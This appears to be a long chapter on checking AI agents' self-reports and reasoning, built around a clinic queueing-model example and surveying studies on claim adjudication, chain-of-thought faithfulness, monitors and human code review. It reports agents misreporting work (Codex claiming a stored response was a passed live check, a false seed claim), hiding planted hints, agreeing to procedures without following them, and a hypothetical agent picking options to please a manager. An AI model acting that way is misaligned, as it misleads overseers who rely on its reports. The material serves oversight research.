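Software can use simple rules to match a claim to the log if the claim names a file or command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich settled 45 per cent of the claims in their study this way. They gave most of the rest to a language model, which they call the adjudicator, along with the log entries that might be relevant, and asked it whether the log supported each claim. To test the adjudicator, they judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its answers.

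| Judgment by hand | Adjudicator: supported | Adjudicator: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56 per cent. Since they would have agreed on about 45 per cent by chance, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

This is too low for the adjudicator to be usable. Its errors also mostly favoured the agent, since it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the log did not support. The adjudicator rated 35.3 per cent of all claims in the study as unsupported, but it failed the test, so this figure can't support any conclusion, and the researchers draw none. The hand judgments can't give the overall rate either, because the 99 claims were not a simple random sample.

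The omission figure is less vulnerable. It depends on which log entries the claims refer to, and a lenient adjudicator would overstate how much of the log a report covers, so true omission would be higher than 0.906.

A team that wants to automate the check could have a language model name the log entry that verifies each outcome, rather than just asking it whether the log supports the report. Ordinary software could then confirm that the entry exists, records a test or simulation, and came after the last change to the agent's model. The text search in the clinic's log would fail because it was neither a test nor a simulation. A person should check anything the software can't confirm. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement, so the team should first compare the results with their own judgments of a few dozen claims.

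### Tools that link claims to evidence

Some researchers are building tools that link each claim to the relevant log entries. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) turn a session into a graph with labelled links from claims to the actions, files and checks that support them. They also keep the original log entries, so a reviewer can trace a claim back to the command that was run. They demonstrate the tool on examples from data analysis and coding.

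Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested a related method more extensively. Their software first uses fixed rules, not a language model, to group the log into units, each containing the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply. A language model called the monitor then reads the grouped log, names the decision the user most needs to check and cites one or two pieces of evidence.

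The researchers tested this on 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw only what came before the objection. With the ordinary log, eight language models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of the sessions. All eight did better with the grouped log, at 37 to 61 per cent. Longer logs were harder for three of the models, whose average with the ordinary log fell from 67 per cent on the shortest third of the sessions to 42 per cent on the longest third. Grouping raised their average on the longest third by 11 points.

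False alarms are also a problem. In a separate test, the language model GLM-5.3 raised an alert in 54 per cent of the sessions that deserved one and 16 per cent of those that did not, when it read the grouped log. The figures for GPT-5.6 Luna were 94 and 84 per cent, so its alerts did little to distinguish the two kinds of session. Better evidence won't solve all of this, because Sun and colleagues examined three models' failures on the 100 sessions and found that the monitor had been given the necessary evidence every time.

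They also built the method into OpenAI's Codex, so that the agent had to review its own evidence at set points. They then ran each of five research tasks twice, with and without the review. One task included checking a live connection to an outside service. Without the review, Codex reported that the check had passed, but the software had only returned a stored response. With the review, Codex found that it had made no live request and reported that the connection was unverified.

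In another task, closer to simulation work, part of the software failed, and Codex continued with a substitute that handled random numbers differently. Without the review, Codex reported using the same seed as the earlier experiment. With the review, it noticed that the same seed no longer produced the same random sequences, corrected the code and reran the comparison. These cases show that such a review can work, but each task was run only once with the review and once without it, so chance could explain some of the differences.

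*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a tool for agents that search the web. The tool picks out the pages the agent's answer is based on and reopens them as live pages with the agent's search terms and filters in place. In 96 tasks, 80.2 per cent of the pages it picked were relevant, and it found 86.3 per cent of the pages a person would need. Someone who relies on the selection could therefore miss an important page.

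Fourteen people then used HANSEL to check some of an agent's answers, and an ordinary interface with source links to check others. Both interfaces showed the agent's full list of steps. When people reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. They were right 82.1 per cent of the time with it and 75 per cent without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Their confidence was clearly higher with HANSEL, at 6.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.8 without it. When the agent's answer was wrong, people using HANSEL still gave a wrong final answer almost a third of the time.

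HANSEL can also make missing evidence obvious. In one task, the agent answered a question about a wheelchair-accessible bar from "domain knowledge" instead of a web page, so HANSEL would have no evidence page to display, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Similarly, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking every outcome claim in a self-report that has no verifying action in the log. For the clinic, that mark would appear beside "All tests pass", ideally with a button that runs the tests.

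## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A reviewer can check the claim "All tests pass" by looking for a test run in the log, but no log entry records the real reason for a choice. Suppose the manager starts a new agent, gives it `visits.csv` as well as the 10-minute average, and asks for the queueing model again. In its decision record, the agent writes that it chose a lognormal distribution because the recorded visits are skewed, with most fairly short and a few very long. The log shows that the agent opened the file, and a reviewer can confirm the skew in a spreadsheet, but the agent might still have chosen the distribution for some other reason.

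If the manager asks why the agent made this choice, she may want the cause, meaning a factor that, if different, would have changed the choice. She may want a justification, a reason that supports the choice and that someone can check. Or she may be satisfied with a plausible account, which only has to make sense to her.

If the agent would have chosen the lognormal distribution for any clinic, the skew justifies the choice but didn't cause it. A plausible explanation may be neither a cause nor a justification. For example, the agent could write that lognormal distributions are standard for primary care visits without having looked for any evidence.

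### Faithfulness and three ways to test it

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for faithfulness than a match between the stated reason and what produced the choice. The steps of a reasoning text must follow sound rules, the conclusion must depend on those steps, and the text must disclose all the relevant causes. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would not change the answer.

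This standard requires a stated reason to be both the actual cause of a choice and a good justification for it, so a text that accurately reported a bad reason would fail. A reviewer should assess the two separately. "I always use this distribution" is a poor justification, but if it is the real reason for the choice, the reviewer would want to know.

The process inside a language model can't be observed, so nobody can directly compare its stated reasons with the real ones. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead had two experts look for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps, in over 1,000 reasoning texts from four language models. Of the 790 texts that led to a correct answer, the experts judged 185 (23 per cent) unfaithful, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful. But the experts' labels depend on how a text reads, so they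 could have accepted false accounts that were well written or rejected true ones that were clumsy.

Experiments get around this problem by changing something and observing whether the choice changes too.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Sign of unfaithfulness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a cue | Adds a hint to the request | The choice follows the hint, but the text doesn't mention it | Covers only the hints that someone thought of |
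| Edit the reasoning text | Cuts it short, paraphrases it or inserts a mistake before the model answers | The answer stays the same | The model may have another route to the same answer |
| Change the named factor | Removes the stated reason from the inputs and reruns the task | The choice stays the same | Needs many runs, and another reason may have taken over |

When experimenters plant a cue, they ask the same question with and without the hint and keep only the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one. They then calculate:

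acknowledgment rate = (changed answers whose text acknowledges the hint) / (all changed answers)

Editing the reasoning text tests whether the answer depends on it. If a language model still answers 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning about the square root of 144, the answer didn't need that step. But the step may still have played a part the first time. Barez and colleagues explain that a language model may recall the answer, calculate it and match it to similar problems all at once, so if one route fails, another can produce the same result.

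The language model may also behave differently simply because the edited text is unnatural. The clinic could run this test only with a language model that returns its full reasoning text, which many providers withhold. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can go further by altering the activity associated with one step and observing the effect on the answer. Changing the named factor is the most practical test for a reviewer outside the laboratory because it requires only editing the inputs and running the agent again.

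### Results with planted cues

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, but according to Barez and colleagues the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. The explanations gave detailed reasons for whichever answer the model had chosen.

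In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited models' reasoning text and found that the text's effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Šekrst (2026) recounts in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* that the reasoning also seemed less faithful in larger models.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which generate long reasoning text before they answer. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

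*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated this design with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options. The five written hints changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size.

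The kind of hint mattered too. The last column of this table gives a comparable situation that the clinic's agent might meet.

| Hint | Acknowledged | Comparable situation at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | The agent reads a decision record from an earlier run |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | The manager mentions what a consultant expects |
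| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | An old result is still in the project folder |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | A test file reveals the expected wait |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | The agent finds waits that the validator had set aside for testing |

The low figure in the first row is the most worrying for the clinic because agents often start by reading earlier work. A new agent might keep the exponential distribution because record 3 used it, then justify the choice with an argument about queueing theory.

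These percentages depend heavily on the method used to decide whether a text acknowledges the hint. Young also used a method that searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to three language models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent, compared with 69.7 from the judge. For the professor hint, the rates were 97.3 and 53.9 per cent. A text that mentions the professor and then presents a separate argument passes the phrase search. The judge could reject the same text because it had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint.

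Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other, although Young describes the ranking of the models as stable across the two. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8 per cent is also nearly twice the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference mainly to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. A team that sees a language model advertised with a faithfulness score should therefore ask how it was measured.

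Young may also have counted some hints as concealed when they had no influence on the answer. Each model answered each question only once without a hint, so if a later answer changed to the hinted option for an unrelated reason, Young counted the change as the hint's effect. The settings Young used reduce random variation but don't eliminate it.

In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Answers to multiple-choice questions can be very short, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the clinic should keep the reasoning text whenever the provider returns it, because a manager who reads only the self-report could miss an influence that the agent mentioned in its reasoning.

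Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also found systematic underreporting of planted hints, in a study with over 9,000 test cases.

### Whether agents do what they say

An agent that gives a reason, states a conclusion and then acts can be inconsistent between reason and conclusion or between conclusion and action. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) separated these two steps by having language models play poker, where software can calculate a sensible action for every decision.

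The agents almost always did what they had said they would. Wang asked them to write their decision on a separate line, and the action contradicted that line in only 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. (DeepSeek-Reasoner wrote the line in only 62 per cent of its responses, so its figure covers those alone.)

Wang also tried to extract the decision from the agents' prose with software that looked for phrases such as "should raise". In this test, 26.4 per cent of Haiku's actions and 22 per cent of Flash-Lite's appeared to contradict what the agent had written. Most of these contradictions were not real, because a player may write that it could call but that raising is stronger, and the software often picked the wrong option from such a sentence. The clinic's decision records avoid this problem by recording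 the option taken in a separate field, which a reviewer can compare with the code.

The agents were less reliable at drawing the right conclusion from their own reasoning. In another part of the study, they had to state their equity (the estimated chance of winning), their pot odds (the cost of staying in, as a share of the pot including that payment), the decision rule and their decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one case, Haiku stated an equity of 0.42, pot odds of 0.167 and the correct rule, but then called instead of raising, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

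Haiku misapplied its own rule in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11 per cent), and all but one of these mistakes were too cautious. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, the rate fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent in a direct comparison. DeepSeek-Reasoner made this kind of mistake in only about 3 per cent of its decisions.

The clinic's agent could do something similar. It might write that it will use the distribution with the best fit, report that the lognormal fits best, and then use the exponential "to keep the model simple". A reviewer can find this mistake by applying the rule to the agent's own numbers, without knowing what caused it. But this checks consistency rather than faithfulness. An agent can follow its rule and still have chosen it because it gives the answer the manager wants.

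Some stated reasons describe a procedure, such as "I chose the lognormal because it fitted best of the three distributions I compared". If the log contains no comparison, that reason can't be the real one. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives a reason to check the log. Shin asked agents running on six language models, all from 2024 or 2025, to work through 50 files one at a time. With the default wording, the agents complied in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it.

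But that result depends on the wording of the request. When the request explicitly prohibited reading the files in a batch, compliance was 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, 10 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and still zero for GPT-4o. In another experiment, one correction from the user made the agents comply in all 30 sessions.

The compliance rate also varied with the task. Agents followed an instruction to find and mask personal data before an analysis in only 4 per cent of sessions, but recorded a rationale for each decision in 97 per cent when asked to. The second figure measures only whether a rationale was present, so a complete set of decision records is no evidence that the reasons in them are true.

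None of these studies tested the reasons agents give for modelling choices. The Luo and Miao experiments came closer to model building, but they tested how agents select results, not whether their stated reasons were the real ones. Multiple-choice questions and poker hands also have a short list of possible answers, while an agent that builds a model can choose from many defensible options and can more easily construct a justification. The published rates are a reason to test the clinic's agent, but they aren't a basis for predicting the result.

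### A rerun test for the clinic

The validator can test the agent's stated reason by removing the skew from the data. She makes a copy of `visits.csv` with visit lengths spread evenly between 1.3 and 18.7 minutes. The new lengths have the same mean (10 minutes) and standard deviation (5 minutes) as the originals, but no skew. She keeps the file name, the request, the language model version and the settings the same.

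She then starts 20 runs with the original file and 20 with the copy. Each run begins in a new session with a clean folder, so no agent can see what another chose. The results below are invented.

| Visit lengths in the file | Runs | Runs that chose lognormal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed (original) | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Not skewed (copy) | 20 | 17 | 0.85 |

The difference is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Agents vary from run to run, so another 40 runs might give a different figure. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance:

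√(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 20) ≈ 0.104

A rough 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.104, or −0.15 to 0.25. (A method designed for small samples gives −0.17 to 0.27.) The validator therefore can't tell whether the skew has a small effect or none. If the two shares stayed at 0.90 and 0.85, she would need about 335 runs of each kind for the interval to exclude zero.

She doesn't need that precision, however. If the agent chose the lognormal distribution only because of the skew, it should rarely choose it without the skew, and the difference should be close to 0.9, but the whole interval is far below that. The test is good evidence that this agent usually chooses the lognormal distribution for this request whether or not the visits are skewed, so the decision record is misleading about how much the data mattered.

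The test doesn't show that the skew had no influence on the original run. The agent may have had two reasons, either of which was enough, like the language model that could reach the square root of 144 in several ways. With the skewed file, it might choose the lognormal distribution because of the skew, and with the other file, because visit lengths can't be negative.

The 17 decision records from the altered data can help test the agent's stated reason. If the agent also wrote there that the visits are skewed, the statement is false for that file, and the reason looks like a stock phrase. If it gave a different reason that is true of the altered file, its explanations depend on the data even though its choice mostly doesn't.

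The result also doesn't identify the real cause, which could be a habit from training, the word "clinic" in the request or an example elsewhere in the project folder. The validator would have to change each of these separately to find out. The result doesn't show that the lognormal distribution is wrong either. It is a reasonable choice for the original visits, and the estimated wait of about 14 minutes depends on their mean and standard deviation, which are the same in both files.

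Suppose instead that the agent had chosen the lognormal distribution in 18 of 20 runs with the skew and 2 of 20 without it. This difference of 0.80 would support the stated reason but wouldn't prove it. The copy has no visit longer than 18.7 minutes, so the agent might be responding to the longest visits rather than to the skew itself. Evenly spread visit lengths also look artificial, which might affect the agent's choice. The validator could repeat the test with another symmetric set of visits to see whether the result holds.

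Forty runs are practical for a small model. At two minutes each, which was typical in the SimuLean tests, they take 80 minutes in total, or less if the scaffold stops each run once the agent has recorded its choice. For a model that takes hours to build, the validator should reserve this test for choices that could change the decision.

### Whether a reviewer needs to know the cause

Barez and colleagues argue against treating reasoning text as an explanation without verifying it. Their case rests partly on the planted cues and partly on how language models calculate. For example, researchers examining the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 by combining a remembered approximate sum with a separate calculation. When they asked how it had found the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

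Barez and colleagues suggest that a language model works on many parts of a problem at once, while text presents steps one at a time, so the text inevitably leaves out some of the process. They also estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers involving reasoning text treated it as a way to interpret the model. They still recommend using reasoning text to communicate and to find errors, with separate tests of whether it influenced the answer.

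Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-cue test counts incompleteness as unfaithfulness. Any short text has to leave something out, and a text that omits the cue may still report other steps that contributed to the answer. In their experiments with multi-step reasoning questions, many of the texts that failed the test were faithful by other measures, including more than half for some language models.

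This criticism is fair to anyone who treats a missing hint as proof that the whole text is false. It should reassure a reviewer less, because the omitted part may be the one that matters. For example, a record might explain the lognormal distribution well but omit that the agent copied it from another clinic's model. That record is incomplete, not false, but the analyst would have looked at the distribution quite differently if she had known.

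Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring an agent's reasoning text will miss some misbehaviour but still shows promise alongside other safety methods. The strongest argument for this view is that a reviewer learns something important if she finds a sentence such as "the manager wants a third nurse, so I'll use the distribution with the longer waits", even though she learns much less from finding nothing of the kind. According to Šekrst, Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that monitoring can flag undesired behaviour but can't rule it out.

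Reasoning text may also be more informative about difficult steps than easy ones. Šekrst cites a study in which the text had more influence on the answer when a problem required more computation. A language model may need to write out the steps to fit a complicated distribution, but it can name a distribution without any visible reasoning. If so, the text is least informative about the quick default choices that a reviewer most wants to examine.

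Korbak and colleagues also warned that this source of evidence could disappear. Training that rewards only correct results could make the reasoning text unreadable, and training that rewards good-looking text could teach a model to leave out whatever its developers would object to. Future models might also reason without producing text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that monitorability (how well others can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning text) is lower in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

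A third view is that a reviewer doesn't need to know what caused an agent's choice if she can check a justification for it. Barez and colleagues describe a version of this argument in medicine. A language model might reach the right diagnosis by copying a similar case, then explain it with textbook knowledge. The explanation doesn't describe what happened inside the model, but it helps a doctor verify the diagnosis. Similarly, if the clinic's visit data are skewed and the lognormal distribution fits them, the analyst can accept the agent's choice of that distribution, whatever led to it.

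This view is right about a single choice when the reviewer has all the evidence and the alternatives have been considered fairly. It fails when the agent chooses among several defensible options in order to please someone. Suppose the manager gives the agent only the 10-minute average, so that both the exponential and the lognormal distribution are defensible. The request includes the sentence "We're hoping to get a third nurse" in 20 runs and omits it in another 20. These numbers are also invented.

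| Request | Runs | Runs that chose exponential | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hope for a third nurse | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Does not mention it | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |

The difference is 0.45, with a rough confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73, so the sentence very probably influenced the choice. Yet all 21 records might contain the same justification for the exponential distribution, that textbooks use it and it needs only an average. A reviewer who examined any one of them would find that the justification was true and the choice defensible.

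Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Position* that when a language model adapts its answers to the user's beliefs, each answer may look coherent, and people can see the problem only by comparing its answers to differently worded requests.

The effect also accumulates over several choices. If a model involves three independent choices, each with two equally good options, an unbiased agent would pick all three options that favour hiring in one run out of eight. An agent biased towards the answer the manager wants could pick all three every time, and checking each justification separately would reveal nothing wrong.

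The cause matters in at least two other situations. One is when the clinic's agent goes on to build models elsewhere. If it chooses the lognormal distribution out of habit, it will probably do so again at the next clinic, where the justification that was valid for this one may not hold. The other is when the cause affects what a test means, for example if the agent chose the distribution because it matched the same waits that the clinic later uses to test the model.

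In all these cases, the reviewer will learn more from changing the inputs than from questioning the agent. If she asks the agent whether the manager's hopes influenced it, she gets another self-report. She can instead remove the sentence that states those hopes and run the task again. Better still, the manager can leave those hopes out of the original request.

### People misreport their reasons too

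Defenders of agents sometimes reply that people are no better at explaining their choices. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that the position could have mattered.

Šekrst describes a more extreme example in patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. When experimenters showed the word "walk" only to the right half of a patient's brain, the patient stood up and walked. The patient then gave a fluent explanation for walking, although the left half, which controls speech, had not received the instruction.

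These experiments are a good argument against holding agents to a standard that no analyst could meet. They don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons, and experiments with planted cues don't show this about language models either, because in both cases the experimenters deliberately introduced a hidden influence. An analyst who spent a week comparing distributions presumably knows more about why she chose one than a shopper knows about why she preferred one pair of stockings to an identical pair.

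The fact that people also give mistaken explanations does not make an agent's stated reason any more reliable. Organisations already require evidence and independent review to guard against mistaken human explanations, so if agents have the same weakness, they need at least the same checks. Agents' mistakes can also spread further than an analyst's, which affect only the models she builds, because a habit of one popular language model could affect thousands of models built for many different people.

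A reviewer can have agents make a modeling choice again from scratch, which a human analyst can't do once she has chosen a distribution, because she remembers what she decided and how she defended it. The clinic can start 40 agents with no memory of one another, change a single fact for half of them, and count the choices in each half.

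## Reviewing and signing off the work

Before the clinic acts on the model, somebody has to decide that it is good enough and sign off on it. Suppose the analyst does this, and the agent has left her a specification file, decision records, a log and a report. Any of these may contain errors, and her sign-off gives little assurance if she would miss most of them.

### What people notice in an agent's record

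*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both the first and the second. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

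In the first study, people used this ordinary display and ran three tasks at once. Adding a pizza to a shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and listing a website's tuna appetisers went wrong in five of ten. Working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Similarly, the clinic's agent fills in a distribution when it has no data on visit lengths.

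The second study tested three shorter summaries that the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the cited summary and 65 per cent with the specification. The specification also took the longest to review. Each design came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

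For the third study, the researchers recruited 12 new people and built a new display. It combined the full record with a list of requirements and assumptions, linked to the relevant steps. It also marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Each person checked four answers with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
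|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, people who caught an error were 41 seconds faster with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so g was 0.67 before the correction and 0.65 after it.

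Going by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because people accepted two correct answers that were rejected with the old one. The new display may have helped people find errors faster, but it didn't help them find more, and people using it were more confident about the errors they missed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may have contributed to this confidence. They based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A tick beside "All tests pass" in the clinic's report would have the same weakness.

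These were web tasks, not modelling, and the samples were too small to establish the size of any effect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) comes closer to modelling. In its main study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct results, visible failures or silent defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed silent defects. They made generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would reveal the defect, or misinterpreted that evidence when they had it. For the clinic's analyst, running the simulation and seeing a plausible wait would be a generic check. Setting every visit to exactly 10 minutes and comparing the result with the formula could expose an error.

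A good display helps people who know what they are looking for. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight people questions about an agent's run, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. With the new interface, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and accuracy rose from 80 to 93 per cent. But they were given questions whose answers were all in the record, while a reviewer of the clinic model also has to think of the right questions.

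### Review of agent-written code in practice

The best evidence on everyday review comes from pull requests. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those with a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% | – |
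| AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |

The paper's text gives 40.34 per cent for mixed review, but its counts give 31.1 per cent. People took part in the recorded review of about one pull request in six. Duma and colleagues caution that maintainers may inspect code without leaving a comment, so people may also have reviewed some of the others.

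*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same pull requests. For OpenAI's Codex, the median time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it was 0.02 hours, or about a minute. That is too short to review much code, although the developers may have read the code before they opened the pull request.

People sometimes review agents' code about as often as they review other people's. In projects with pull requests from both, people took part in the recorded review of 30.1 per cent of agents' pull requests and 30.8 per cent of people's. But 26 per cent of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 per cent on people's. Counting human comments would therefore overstate how much people had evaluated the agents' code.

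Review may also depend on who submits the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, contributors who owned little of a project's code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. Without AI, the reverse was true. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects, where people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that had no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

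*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The total number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

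The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about 50 per cent.

Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses defects and hard-to-maintain code. The measure is even less reassuring for a simulation. Users complain when a program crashes, but if the clinic hires a third nurse because the simulation used a wrong distribution, waits will be short and nobody will find out that two nurses would have been enough.

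*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, and 61.1 per cent said they required more evidence for AI-authored changes. If some doubt remained, 43.9 per cent would block an AI-authored change, while 19.4 per cent would block a human-authored one. For AI-authored code, 55.2 per cent counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5 per cent for human-authored code.

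*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which seems to report the same survey, found that reviewers did not reject code just because an AI wrote it. They wanted a limited change, a reason that fitted the project, checks beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the extra work, which Rahman and colleagues call reviewability debt.

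These are statements about what people would do, and their actual behaviour may differ. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers judged proposed code changes labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code for a large product, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Few watched an agent at work, and those who did mostly skimmed its log. Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan or treated passing tests as a guarantee that the work was correct. Both shortcuts are risky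 because agents depart from their plans and tests can miss faults.

### An order for the review

The analyst should read the agent's report last. If she starts with it, she will have a reasonable account of the process in mind before she has examined anything, and such accounts helped persuade people in the web studies to accept wrong answers.

| Step | What the analyst does | When she sends the model back |
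|---|---|---|
| 1. Question and boundary | Compares the specification file with the manager's request, and asks a nurse to read one simulated day | The model measures the wrong wait, or nobody goes to lunch |
| 2. Consequential choices | Recalculates the effect of each choice that could change the advice | A choice has no evidence, and another option would reverse the advice |
| 3. Data handling | Counts weeks and visits before and after cleaning, and looks at what the agent removed | Nobody can justify an exclusion |
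| 4. Tests | Reruns the tests and the simulation on the final version, and adds tests of her own | A test fails, or she can't reproduce the wait |
| 5. Log | Reads every entry that changed or deleted a file, and a random sample of the rest | An entry contradicts something she has already accepted |
| 6. Report | Compares each claim with her findings | The conclusion goes further than the results |

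The order saves time because an early failure makes the later steps unnecessary. If the manager wanted the wait on Monday mornings and the agent modelled the whole week, there is no point in testing the code yet.

In step 4, the analyst should include tests whose answers she knows without the model. For example, ten patients an hour need 100 minutes of a nurse's time, so with only one nurse the queue should grow all day. The comparison with fixed 10-minute visits is another such test. The agent's own tests are useful, but they may be based on the same misunderstanding that caused an error.

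Step 5 is necessary because finished work can hide how the agent produced it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors. But a random sample is a weak way to find a rare fault. Suppose that 60 log entries changed no files and three of them are faulty. The chance that a sample of 10 includes at least one faulty entry is:

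1 − (50 × 49 × 48) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.43

The analyst therefore first reads all the log entries that record changed or deleted files. She uses the sample to look for kinds of problem she hadn't thought of, such as a warning that the agent ignored.

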